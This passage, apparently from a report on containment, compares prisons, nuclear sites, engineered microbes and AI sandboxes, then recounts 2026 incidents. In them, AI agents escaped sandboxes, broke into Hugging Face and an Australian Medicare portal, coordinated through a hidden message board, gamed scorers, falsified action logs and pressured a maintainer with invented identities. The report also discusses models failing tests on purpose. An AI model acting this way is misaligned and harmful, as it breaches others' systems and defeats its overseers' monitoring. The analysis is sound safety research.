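Three barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts seem to offer excellent protection. If they fail independently, all three fail together only once in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose there is also a common cause, such as a power cut or a mistaken belief, that defeats all three barriers once in 1,000 attempts. With *c* for the chance of the common cause, *p* for the chance that each barrier fails on its own and *n* for the number of barriers, the chance of total failure is:

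*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*

This comes to just over 0.001, about 1,000 times as high as one in a million. The table shows the effect of strengthening or adding barriers without removing the common cause.

| Barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each failing once in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three, each failing once in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
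| Four, each failing once in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Neither improvement makes a noticeable difference, whereas halving the chance of the common cause would almost halve the total risk. But testing the barriers one at a time is unlikely to reveal the common cause, because it raises the failure rate of each barrier in the first row only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and it would take tens of thousands of tests to tell those rates apart.

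At Minot the common cause was the belief that the missiles carried no warheads. If each of the four crews had independently missed one check in 100, all four would have missed the warheads once in 100 million such movements. But if crews who believed a missile was unarmed skipped the check half the time, all four would have skipped it one time in 16 (0.5^4). The checks may have been very reliable for missiles that crews knew to be armed, but they mattered most for missiles that crews wrongly thought were unarmed. Some other crews interviewed by the board did not think that "verify" required them to look at the missile.

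Problems with money or management can also weaken several barriers at once. At Y-12, spending limits contributed to fewer patrols and slow repairs, and some officials thought they were also why the site had dropped plans for another barrier around the uranium building. At Clinton, the same complacency affected the gate, the cells and the night counts, which had appeared to be separate barriers.

An AI developer might combine a restricted network, an automated monitor and a human reviewer. If the staff wrongly believed that a test machine had no internet connection, they might set the monitor to ignore network activity and tell the reviewer to do the same. That one mistake would weaken all three safeguards. The arithmetic also treats the common cause as chance, but a prisoner who studies the routine can look for a shared weakness and choose when to use it.

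### When extra guards reduce security

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that extra protection, such as more guards, can make nuclear sites less safe in three ways. An added guard may turn out to be an insider threat or may cause an accident. Guards may take less care because they expect somebody else to act. Managers who feel better protected may take greater risks.

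Because any guard could become an insider thief, adding guards beyond a certain number can increase the total risk. Suppose the annual risk of a successful attack by outsiders is 1 per cent with one guard and halves with each guard added, while every guard brings a 0.1 per cent risk of insider theft. The total risk falls from 1.1 per cent with one guard to about 0.53 per cent with four. A fifth guard raises it to about 0.56 per cent, because the added risk of theft is greater than the reduction in risk from outsiders. These numbers are invented, and a real site could not measure its risks this precisely, but the total must eventually rise if each new guard adds a fixed risk and a shrinking benefit.

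At Minot and Pirbright, people relied on other barriers they knew about. Minot fits Sagan's second argument, because the first crew could expect one of the three later checks to catch a mistake, and each later crew could assume that an earlier one had already looked. Pirbright fits his third, because the Defra official tolerated live virus in the drains when he trusted the treatment plant at the end of them.

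Sagan did not claim that redundancy is useless, and the convoy crew at Barksdale was a redundant check that worked. The crew had taken no part in loading the missiles at Minot, which may have helped, although the Air Force's investigators found problems with discipline at both bases. In practice, then, a second check is most useful when the person making it has no reason to rely on the first.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

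Sociologists and political scientists disagree about whether good management can prevent such failures indefinitely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

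Perrow thought that unforeseen interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement, whereas tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly. He doubted that an organisation could do both.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous, complicated work with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. The group, whose work became known as high-reliability theory, attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff take charge in an emergency. For example, even a low-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

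Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's gave the better account. No accidental nuclear detonation had occurred, which seemed to favour high-reliability theory, but he found many more close calls than the official record of success suggested, and evidence that military organisations had been reluctant to learn from them.

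The five inquiries do not settle the argument between normal accident theory and high-reliability theory. Pirbright comes closest to a normal accident, since the outbreak probably required live virus in the waste, a leaking pipe, heavy rain, digging and a lorry taking a particular road. The other failures were simpler. The Minot crews had plenty of time to look at the missiles, and nobody at Clinton needed to understand complex systems to see the danger of an unsearched bag. Better discipline could have prevented these failures, as high-reliability theory would predict.

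An organisation may not be able to keep up that discipline when nothing goes wrong for years. The Defense Science Board argued that the armed forces had handled nuclear weapons competently for decades and that there was little mystery about how to do so again. But the close calls Sagan described date from those decades, so the earlier standard may have been lower than the board believed. Success can also weaken discipline. Spratt thought that nearly 50 years without infections on farms around Pirbright might have led to complacency.

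An AI developer would face this difficulty even if its containment worked well at first. With each year that passed without an escape, staff would have less reason, from their own experience, to put up with inconvenient precautions.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Governments order inquiries after failures, so they contain very little information about sites where custody succeeded. Investigators found that faults at Whitemoor, Pirbright and Y-12 had been known before the failures, but this does not establish how dangerous such faults are. Suppose every site that fails has a known fault beforehand. If 80 per cent of the sites that do not fail also have one, finding a fault should raise the estimated odds of failure by a factor of only 1.25 (100/80). If 10 per cent have one, the odds should rise by a factor of ten.

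A few of the inquiries include a rough comparison. For example, Pantex, another American weapons plant, in Texas, treated its cameras as critical equipment, so federal rules required repairs to start within 24 hours. Y-12 gave its cameras a lower priority that allowed delay. This supports the view that slow repairs mattered, but the comparison covers only two sites, and Pantex faced no similar intrusion that night.

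Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Managers in a large prison receive many memos about security, and an inquiry has no reason to publish the ones that came to nothing, so the governor's memo at Whitemoor reads more like a prediction now than it did at the time. The warnings at Pirbright are stronger evidence because the safety officer repeated them for four years and named the part that probably failed. Even so, Spratt thought virus had probably been leaking into the soil for months or years before the outbreak, so anyone who postponed the repair during that time would have seen no harm from the delay.

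Investigators can also disagree about causes even when they agree about the facts. The Air Force's first investigation treated the Minot flight as an isolated incident involving a few airmen, while the Defense Science Board blamed a decline across the Department of Defense. These explanations call for different remedies. The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties, which would be enough only if the problem lay mainly with those people.

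Some inquiries have aims besides finding the cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticised a later task force for moving from fixing the Air Force's problems to promoting nuclear weapons. The defence secretary had encouraged this by asking the task force both to examine controls and to strengthen confidence in the American deterrent.

Barriers that work seldom receive as much attention as those that fail. The second leak at Pirbright is an exception, because ministers were already watching the site when the repaired drains contained the virus. The mistake at Minot would not have reached a Senate committee if the first crew had checked the missiles properly, because they would have found it within the hour and corrected a work sheet.

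## Controlled tests of containment

An inquiry follows a failure, but in a controlled test someone deliberately arranges an attack or escape attempt and records the result whether or not the barrier holds. Governments and researchers have tested nuclear plants, engineered bacteria, human keepers and AI sandboxes this way. The tests differ mainly in who or what tries to get past the barrier.

| Test | Adversary | The barrier passes if |
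|---|---|---|
| Mock attack on a nuclear plant | Trained people with simulated weapons | Guards protect the key safety equipment |
| Escape assay | Random mutation in billions of bacteria | Almost no cells survive without a laboratory nutrient |
| AI-box role-play | A person playing the AI | The person playing the keeper refuses to let the AI out |
| Sandbox benchmark | An AI model told to escape | The model fails to retrieve a text stored outside |

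### Mock attacks on US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian nuclear plants, calls its mock attacks force-on-force inspections. The attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop them. At the two licensed fuel plants that hold highly enriched uranium, the attackers may also try to steal it.

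A background paper by NRC staff describes the procedure for mock attacks on nuclear power plants. Inspectors first spend a week touring the plant, rehearsing attacks on paper and writing scenarios aimed at its weak points. Over the next two weeks the mock attackers practise, while the plant's managers prepare the simulations and may object to anything they consider unrealistic. The attacks take place the week after. Weapons fire laser beams instead of bullets, and a second set of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

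In each exercise, the attackers try to destroy a "target set", a minimum combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage. The exercise is effective if the guards protect the set, marginal if the attackers destroy only part of it before the guards stop them, and ineffective if the attackers destroy all of it.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises at 18 sites in 2025, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year. The failure rate in 2025 was 6 per cent, but with so few exercises the true rate could be as high as 18 per cent. The NRC classed all eight failures as findings of very low security significance, its mildest category.

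NRC staff say the exercises still reveal weaknesses that do not show up in written security plans, even at plants that have been inspected several times before. This is a good reason to run them whatever the pass rate.

#### The attacker that plants must be able to defeat

The mock attackers represent a "design basis threat", which sets the number, training, weapons and tactics of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The details are secret. A 2007 revision allowed for more than one team attacking from several directions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

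When the NRC revised its design basis threat (DBT) in 2003, it called the new version the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law. The limit therefore depends partly on what private guards can manage, and real attackers may exceed it. When asked in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* whether any exercise can fully prepare a plant for a real attack, the NRC replies that its programme should prepare a plant for an attack "equivalent to the DBT". Lyman (2026) points out in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC has never required plants to defend against jets or drones.

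Earlier exercises did not even test plants against the full official threat. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) examined the programme that ran from 1991 to 2001. The official in charge said the NRC had left out some of the attackers' abilities because the plants would otherwise have lost too often and the programme might have been abolished. The Department of Energy, by contrast, tested its own nuclear sites against the full threat and often went beyond it.

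#### Advance notice

The NRC tells plants in advance of exercises. Its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that the notice is for safety and gives the plant time to organise two sets of guards. In the 1990s plants had up to 12 months' notice, and many used it to hire guards, add barriers or train for the test. They could go back to their usual arrangements afterwards.

GAO compared the results of 80 evaluations, each of which included several exercises:

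| Defences during the evaluation | Evaluations | Attackers won at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beforehand | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

The real difference may have been larger. An NRC official told GAO that the written reports had left out many reinforcements, and that in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, plants used more guards than their security plans called for, by an average of 80 per cent. If so, some plants in the second row also had extra guards, and plants with only their ordinary defences might have done worse.

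In November 2000 the NRC stopped plants from adding guards and barriers for the test, and after 2001 it introduced better-trained attackers. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* reports that a leak about the planned scenario may still have helped the guards in a later exercise that GAO auditors watched.

Advance notice of a test also hides ordinary inattention. The officer at Y-12 who silenced an alarm without looking outside would probably have looked if he had been expecting a mock attack that week. A pass therefore shows that a plant can defend itself against the assumed attacker when its guards are ready, but is much weaker evidence that it can do so when they aren't expecting an attack.

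#### Changes from 2026

The NRC is making the exercises less demanding. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) describes staff plans to cap how many of the threat's features a scenario can combine, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. Staff would also stop live tests of some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. They proposed dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective", which they thought had encouraged both sides to treat the exercise as a contest.

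The commissioners went further in April 2026, deciding that after the current three-year cycle the NRC will watch a single exercise that the plant runs itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the revised inspections will keep the same goals at about half the cost.

Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that a plant running its own test has too many chances to make sure its guards win. The staff paper itself listed the risk that oversight would look less independent. Plants do have their own reasons to find weaknesses, and managers may be more candid if losing a test carries no penalty. But if the pass rate rises after 2028, it will be hard to tell whether the guards have improved or the attacks have become easier.

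### Escape assays for engineered microbes

Biologists can test containment on a scale that no other field can match. They alter bacteria so that the cells need a substance found only in the laboratory, then carry out an escape assay:

1. Grow the bacteria with the substance.
2. Move a known number of cells to a medium without it.
3. Count the colonies that grow anyway.
4. Divide the number of colonies by the number of cells to get the escape frequency.

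The usual benchmark, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), is no more than one survivor in 10^8 cells. A 1,000-litre tank with a billion cells per millilitre holds 10^15 cells, so even at the benchmark rate, 10 million would survive.

Two teams reported much lower escape frequencies in 2015. Both used a strain of *E. coli* with one "word" of the genetic code free for a new use, and each assigned it to a synthetic amino acid not found in nature. Mandell and colleagues, in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, redesigned essential enzymes to work only with the synthetic amino acid. They found no escapes among about 10^12 cells over two weeks. Rovner and colleagues, in *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, made three essential proteins depend on a synthetic amino acid. Their best strain produced no escapes from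 about 10^11 cells in 7 days on solid medium or 20 days in liquid.

As with prisons that have no recorded escapes, the upper bound on the rate is 3/*n*. This is three in 10^12 for the first result and three in 10^11 for the second, roughly 3,000 and 300 times below the NIH benchmark. Even at the lower of these bounds, the 1,000-litre tank could contain 3,000 survivors, although the true number might be zero.

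These results are strong because mutations occur whether or not they help the cell, and a cell that needs three changes gains little from having only one. If each change occurred independently in one cell in 10^7, all three would occur together in one cell in 10^21.

The main danger is a common-cause failure, in which a single mutation bypasses all three at once. For example, one of the molecules that carry amino acids to a growing protein could change so that it inserts a natural amino acid wherever the synthetic one belongs. Rovner's team deleted genes that could have mutated in this way. Mandell's team also tested whether bacteria could escape by picking up genes from other bacteria, and found that their strains resisted this well.

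A genetic engineer who knew the design could restore the natural versions of the genes with ordinary laboratory methods, instead of waiting for one cell in 10^21 to escape. The assay is therefore excellent evidence about bacteria left to themselves but almost no evidence about an intelligent adversary. The same is true of software tests that feed a program random input, even if they try millions of inputs.

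### Role-plays with a human keeper

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, began testing some people's claim that they would simply refuse to let a contained AI out. He played the AI in a text conversation, and someone who believed that no AI could persuade them played the keeper.

The keeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or make real threats. Both players agreed to publish only the result.

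Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI against two keepers in 2002, and both let him out. He later played three more games for stakes of thousands of dollars, won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped. Even if the keepers had been a random sample of the public, three wins in five games would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

The participants were far from a random sample. They had volunteered because they were confident, which could have made them harder to persuade than most people, or less careful. They were not trained guards, and nothing dangerous would have happened if they gave in. Without the transcripts, nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would have worked on someone guarding something dangerous.

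Yudkowsky's wins are still more informative than his losses. They suggest that an ordinary human can use text alone to persuade some confident people to open the box, so a superhuman system presumably could too. The two keepers who held out showed only that they could resist him for one conversation.

#### Persuading donors and persuading guards

Newer research has measured the persuasiveness of actual AI systems. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

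This study avoids two weaknesses of the role-plays because it used a real AI and real money. It is also good evidence against treating the best human persuaders as the upper limit for an AI, so a keeper who has passed a test against a skilled human may still be vulnerable to an AI.

But a guard should be harder to persuade than a donor, though the donation figures cannot show how much harder. Giving to charity is allowed, most people approve of it, and nobody has told the donor to refuse. A guard knows that opening the container is forbidden and that he may lose his job for doing it. He can also expect the AI to try to persuade him, and he can end the conversation or ask a colleague.

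Prolonged contact favours the AI, however, because a guard may deal with the same system every day for months. At Clinton, patient prisoners managed to deceive staff. Suppose a skilled human would persuade a guard in one conversation in 1,000, and an AI in three in 1,000. Over 1,000 independent conversations, the chance of at least one success would be 63 per cent for the human and 95 per cent for the AI. These rates are invented, but they show how a guard who almost always refuses can still be a weak barrier.

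A more relevant experiment would use trained guards with orders to refuse, a real penalty for giving in, and repeated contact over several weeks. It should also apply the two-person rule, as a careful developer probably would.

### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published SandboxEscapeBench, a direct test of AI sandboxes (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026). In each of its 18 scenarios, the researchers put a model in a sandbox that contains a known type of weakness and tell it to get out. In the main test, they do not tell the model what the weakness is. The model succeeds if it retrieves a line of text stored outside the sandbox.

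The sandbox sits inside an outer sandbox with no known weaknesses, so a model that escapes the inner one should still be contained. Each model had five attempts at each scenario. Nobody monitored the attempts or tried to stop them, and the model had no need to hide what it was doing.

In results added soon after publication, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario.

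That does not mean it could escape from any sandbox, because the researchers had planted every weakness, and all were of types that defenders already knew about and could fix. The benchmark does not test whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a well-maintained sandbox or escape while a keeper is watching. The result is a strong warning to developers who use a standard sandbox without checking its configuration. Marchand and colleagues advise them not to rely on that type of sandbox alone.

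A model's failure is also hard to interpret. If it fails all five attempts at a scenario, its true chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 45 per cent (0.55^5 is about 5 per cent). Models also succeeded more often when the researchers let them work for longer. Many of the original attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford hundreds.

While developing the test, the researchers had to close four unintended ways out that models had used. A container in everyday use probably has more of these than a small test built by specialists.

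The design also depends on the outer sandbox, whose strength the benchmark does not measure. If a model also got through that sandbox, it would have escaped for real. In 2026, AI systems did break out during evaluations that were not meant to test escape.

### Stronger adversaries and adversaries that hold back

A test measures containment only against the adversary that took part in it. A stronger adversary with the same access could presumably get out wherever a weaker one did. It may also get out where the weaker one failed, and the difference between their results can be very large.

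Suppose an escape takes 10 steps, and an adversary has to get every step right. The table shows the chance of escape if the steps are independent.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of escape |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A developer who tested the container 300 times with the weakest of these adversaries would have about a 75 per cent chance of seeing no escape. The middle one would escape about one time in three. It is less than twice as likely to succeed at each step, but that advantage multiplies over the 10 steps.

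Testers can partly make up for a weak adversary by helping it. In one version of their benchmark, Marchand and colleagues told two of the models what the weakness was. A container that holds when the adversary knows its design has passed a harder test than one that relies on secrecy. But a human or an older AI may not be a realistic substitute for a superhuman system, however much help it gets.

The alternative is to use the new system itself as the adversary, but its failure to escape is informative only if it tried. In SandboxEscapeBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its allowance in 92 per cent of its failed attempts, and it often questioned whether it was authorised. Its score probably understates what it could do, although there is no sign that it was hiding an ability.

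A system that recognises a test may also fail on purpose, because looking harmless could win it more freedom later. Human attackers can also fail deliberately, though bacteria cannot. GAO noted that some of the mock attackers in the 1990s were off-duty guards or managers from the plant's own company, who might have preferred the defenders to win.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new system is capable of escaping from a certain container, and that a capable system would succeed in 90 per cent of its attempts. In a test, the system does not escape. If the developer is sure that it tried, the chance that it is capable falls from 50 to 9 per cent. If a capable system would try half the time, the chance falls only to 35 per cent. If a capable system would never try, the chance stays at 50 per cent, however many times the developer repeats the test.

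## Containment failures by AI systems in 2026

In 2026 several AI systems crossed containment boundaries without being asked to, unlike in controlled tests, where researchers ask a system to escape. Most of these cases happened while developers were training the systems or testing something else. The table covers five of the cases.

| Case | Boundary meant to hold | How it failed | Who noticed first |
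|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Sandboxes with no internet access and no contact between agents | Agents overcame it | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models at three organisations, disclosed in July | Test networks closed to the internet | Misconfigured | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models at a testing contractor, disclosed in August | Simulated company network | Misconfigured or misunderstood | The contractor |
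| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests, July | Limits of the task, with internet access allowed | Sandbox held, but agents misused the internet | AISI |
| OpenAI agent at an Australian Medicare portal, June | The portal's own access controls | Agent overcame them | OpenAI |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent's sandbox was meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for each other and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

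The agents overcame a real barrier, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and some of the flaws were previously unknown. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The internal model did most of the damage.

The behaviour had begun two months earlier, during training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a summary of OpenAI's technical report, dates the first relevant activity to 8 May. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent without internet access a task that required files from the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note on the package service asking for a missing file, and other agents began adding their own notes.

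OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack:

1. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
2. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.
3. On 4 July the package service broke down under the agents' activity. Security staff rebuilt it, which also happened to erase the message board.

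The leaders who handled the July breakdown did not know about the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet and set up a new board.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to security tests.

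Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data were affected. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert the day before. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

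#### What outside investigators found

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

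Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours they worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the work. They wrongly inferred that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

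Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found falsified passages, all minor, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

Not every agent took part. Some read the message board, described the activity in their reasoning as unethical or as hacking, and left it. Others noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One agent held back until another posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation.

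The investigators had much less freedom than a prison inspector. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had to use AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they said these agents were often unreliable. They did not cover the early events in training or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which were outside their scope, so the only public account of those events is OpenAI's. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data to conduct a thorough inquiry.

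### Test networks open to the internet

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but configuration errors had left internet access open, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that some of the tests dated back to April. The first breach may therefore have gone unnoticed for months.

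OpenAI had a similar case at Irregular, a contractor that tests its models. During an exercise involving a fictional company, the models broke into a real website with the same name. OpenAI says the models had internet access by mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that the access was deliberate, to make the test realistic, but that OpenAI and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

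In English prison terms, these cases are closer to releases in error than to escapes, because those responsible for containing the models had left a way out open. The models also had some reason to treat whatever they found outside as part of the exercise, though neither fact reduced the harm to the organisations they broke into.

Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

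### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. The agent read some internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

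The agent's task was to research public spending, so it may well have been allowed to use the internet. The barrier that failed belonged to the Australian government, which did not know that anyone was testing it.

Documents released to the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out by date, show how slowly the news travelled:

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
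|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident, after reviewing past runs | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for a day and a half. The agency rated the impact as low, which was reasonable given what the agent had taken. But the rating was based only on the damage, not on how the breach had happened, and nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute for nine days.

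### AISI's 122 runs

The closest figure to a failure rate comes from a July test in which AISI gave seven models a security challenge on simulated networks, across 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier.

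One of the 10 runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–14% |

The intervals assume that the runs were independent, but one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so the table may overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour without help from an earlier run.

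AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the 8 per cent figure is not an escape rate. The closest prison equivalent is an offence committed on temporary release. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not previously been clear that models needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

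No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox or tried to. The method used for prisons with no escapes gives an upper bound of about 2.5 per cent on the escape rate per run, based on 122 runs without an escape. That bound is of little use here because an agent that already has internet access has little reason to break out.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. They stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring on the evaluation itself. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

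### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI quarantined the weights of its research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. It also began building more isolated sandboxes and training models to stop when a task is impossible.

The change most relevant to the June warning is that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, an unexplained severe alert should be enough to stop the run.

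OpenAI may already have failed to meet that standard. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. If so, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting breaches than at stopping them. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

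Anthropic halted external security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. AISI is tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

### Official responses since October

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach, including that it consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. It also plans a new regulator and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the recommendations against the evidence. They can do so for the inquiries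 into Pirbright and Clinton. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

A parliamentary committee made 46 recommendations in its final report, and Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes two that bear directly on containment. Neither is law yet. The first would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. The second would stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to penalise the companies that made them. This would address a fear of punishment like the one that discourages laboratories from reporting infections.

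California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of the incidents public. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. No court has tested these claims, and not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

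If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of OpenAI's incidents. Public disclosures also tend to be late and incomplete. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents that Manifold Security collected from across the industry, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, but its count should be easy to check because it uses only public cases.

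Dividing the number of incidents by the number of agent runs would give a misleading overall rate. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions" of runs. If there were two billion, 80 incidents would be one in 25 million, compared with one in 12 at AISI. Most of OpenAI's runs probably gave the agent little opportunity or reason to cross a boundary, while AISI's gave it both. OpenAI's count also excludes any kinds of incident that the review was not designed to detect.

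### Old causes and new ones

Several of these failures are similar to past failures at prisons and nuclear sites. The June alert at OpenAI resembles the alarm that an officer silenced at Y-12. As at Pirbright, people in different parts of an organisation each had information that the others needed. The open test networks are like the missiles at Minot, because a mistaken belief about what was connected made every later precaution seem unnecessary.

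Other causes have no close parallel. OpenAI accidentally set its agents tasks that they could complete only by breaking out, which a prison does not do to its prisoners. The effect was strong. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some training runs, the company had also rewarded agents that got their results by exploiting flaws in their surroundings. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such unsanctioned actions "genie behavior".

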